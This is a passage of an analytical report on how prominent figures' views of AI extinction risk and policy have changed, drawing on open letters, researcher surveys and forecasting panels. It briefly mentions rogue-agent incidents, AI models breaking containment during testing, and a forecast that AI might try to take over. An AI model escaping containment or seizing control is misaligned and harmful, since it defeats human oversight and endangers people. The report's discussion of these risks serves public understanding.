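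### Emphasis and policy

The company heads have shifted their focus in opposite directions. By November 2026 Altman was talking mainly about loss of control, which had been Hinton's main subject since 2023, while Musk had turned to abundance. Bengio now considers a dictatorship built with AI more likely than loss of control, and LeCun talks about the harm done by the warnings themselves. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and LeCun have all discussed the rogue-agent incidents, but they disagree about what explains them.

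On policy, Altman has moved first towards the safety advocates, then away from them, then partly back. His licensing proposal of May 2023 was close to what Bengio wanted, but by 2025 he opposed prior approval. The limits he proposed in November 2026 resemble those implied by Hinton's comparison of AI with medicines and Bengio's demand for proof of safety, though Altman hasn't said who would check.

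Musk prefers that rivals, not governments, test one another's models. LeCun accepts safety standards but opposes slowing down. Yudkowsky has wanted a worldwide ban since 2023. The statements Hinton and Bengio have signed show that they have moved some way towards him on this.

### Four joint statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Fortune (2023) reported that Musk was among more than 1,100 signatories, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) confirmed that Bengio had also signed.

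The other four did not sign, for different reasons. Hinton was still at Google and didn't want to criticise AI companies publicly before he left. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and LeCun disagreed with its premise. Altman ran OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4.

Two months later Altman joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as a signatory. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. LeCun and Musk did not sign.

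The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* proposed no policy, which made it easy for rivals to sign. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and publicize that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

The next statement, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, went much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the text posted in *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

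The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures had backed the warning. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hinton and Bengio signed but Altman, Musk and LeCun did not, although some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did.

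Hinton and Bengio had endorsed something close to Yudkowsky's policy without sharing his near-certainty. This is consistent, because a 10 to 20% chance of extinction is high enough to justify a ban for anyone who thinks waiting does relatively little harm. Their version also allows the ban to be lifted if scientists and the public agree, and it doesn't mention chips, inspections or airstrikes. Hinton has continued to say that AI development won't stop, so he probably signed more because he would like a ban than because he expects one.

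On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They wanted developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the scientists were concerned about "AI models breaking containment during testing" (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

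Hinton and Bengio signed again, and LeCun again did not. His absence is a little surprising, because if he is right that badly built sandboxes caused the incidents, better containment is the obvious remedy. He might object to an international regulator or to the other signatories. Reuters reported his view of the incidents but gave no reason for his not signing.

Among the six, advocates and company heads signed two statements together in 2023 but did not sign either of the two later ones together. This is weak evidence that the camps have moved apart, because company heads would have found the later two hard to sign whatever they believed. One would have banned what their companies were trying to build, and the other was a letter from scientists.

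Two further documents from 2026 suggest that the companies were moving back towards the other camp. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of one.

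In September six companies, including OpenAI and Musk's xAI, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. Reuters noted that the accord had no formal enforcement mechanism. A month later, the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse a text in public, but it shows very little about how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the probability at 1% could sign the May 2023 statement as sincerely as someone who puts it at 99%. A signature also doesn't show that the signatory agrees with the organisers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) warned that its explanations of the letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Nor does signing commit anyone to act on the text. Musk signed the pause letter and founded xAI in the same year.

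Missing signatures are even harder to interpret. Neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun signed the pause letter, Yudkowsky because he was far more worried than its signatories and LeCun because he was far less worried.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Six famous people may not be typical of their field, but the surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues show much the same pattern. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060. By autumn 2023 it was 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, while the median estimates of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10%.

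Other views about the outcome also stayed the same. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of matching them.

The median extinction estimates may have stayed the same because the two questions that Grace and colleagues asked in both 2022 and 2023 set no deadline. A researcher who was already sure that human-level AI would come eventually could expect it 13 years sooner without changing their estimate of the risk.

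Only 15% of the researchers contacted took the 2023 survey, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to reply. As a check on this, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Grace, who led the surveys, reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 but listed its results as "coming soon", so the published answers predate reasoning models and agents.

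Researchers' estimated dates have probably moved again since. In 2023 they thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving such a problem by 2040.

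The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent data from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute asked the panel in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

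Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's importance both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. This is real convergence, because the same people answered the same question twice, but they were not rating AI's danger. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents changed their rating by no more than one point.

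The panel's forecasts also suggest that most of the six expect AGI unusually early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Part of the difference is due to how AGI is defined, since the institute requires it to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable price.

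In its next wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Forecasters on both sides thought rapid progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt.

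If they are right, someone who comes to expect faster progress should also become more worried. Suppose a forecaster accepts both medians, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%. Their overall estimate should double, from

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

to 8%. The institute hadn't asked this question in earlier waves, so nobody can yet say whether the panel's estimates have risen in this way. It is a good question to repeat.

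### Eight weeks of argument

People might disagree about the risk simply because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for this, since it found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the idea more directly in an eight-week study in spring 2023. It followed a forecasting tournament the previous summer in which specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely. The study's 11 worried participants were all specialists, and most of its 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

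The worried group and the sceptics hardly converged, and their final median estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12% respectively. Even half the worried group's estimate would have been more than 80 times the sceptics'. The journalist Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, because people given so much of both would then have moved further.

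That conclusion is sound for people like the participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. Someone who has never thought about the subject may be easier to persuade. Bengio changed his mind partly by reading about AI safety, although he had also just seen GPT-4. The participants had eight weeks of arguments but few new facts about how advanced AI behaves. Hinton and LeCun have since had more than three years of arguments and new facts, and they remain about as far apart as the participants were.

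### Other people with a record

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, seems at first to have become much more pessimistic. In 2023 he put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%. On 10 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

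That remark requires a lower probability than it seems to. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If *p* is the chance of dying in an AI accident, and other causes keep their shares of the remainder, AI becomes the likeliest cause when

*p* > 0.25 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 20%. His remark is therefore compatible with only a small increase, or none if he now thinks that powerful AI is almost certain to arrive in his listeners' lifetimes.

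In Toronto he suggested that AI might try to take over within three years, and said the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people who followed the field closely. In September he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, while warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Dario Amodei's estimate has changed little. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, a range that Axios still quoted in 2026. By 2025 he was putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which matches the top of his earlier range but refers to a vaguer outcome. His position on policy has changed more. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which contained no specific proposals, and by September 2026 he was calling for slower development.

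Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the extinction sentence alongside Hassabis. Three years later she told Royle that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing, though she still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about the risk. Her record shows no clear change, because the sentence she signed and "not zero" are both compatible with almost any number, even if "not zero" sounds milder than a comparison with nuclear war.

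The accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have not become more worried either. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, the political committee that supports industry-friendly AI policies.

Jensen Huang was as dismissive as ever in September 2026, when he called the track record of those who predict doom "literally horrible", Scribner reported. But in the same interview he said that labs that don't have control of their AI shouldn't ship it, according to Constantin. Nvidia also signed that month's White House accord. Hinton also thinks companies shouldn't release models they can't control, but he wants independent evaluators to make that judgment, whereas the accord is voluntary.
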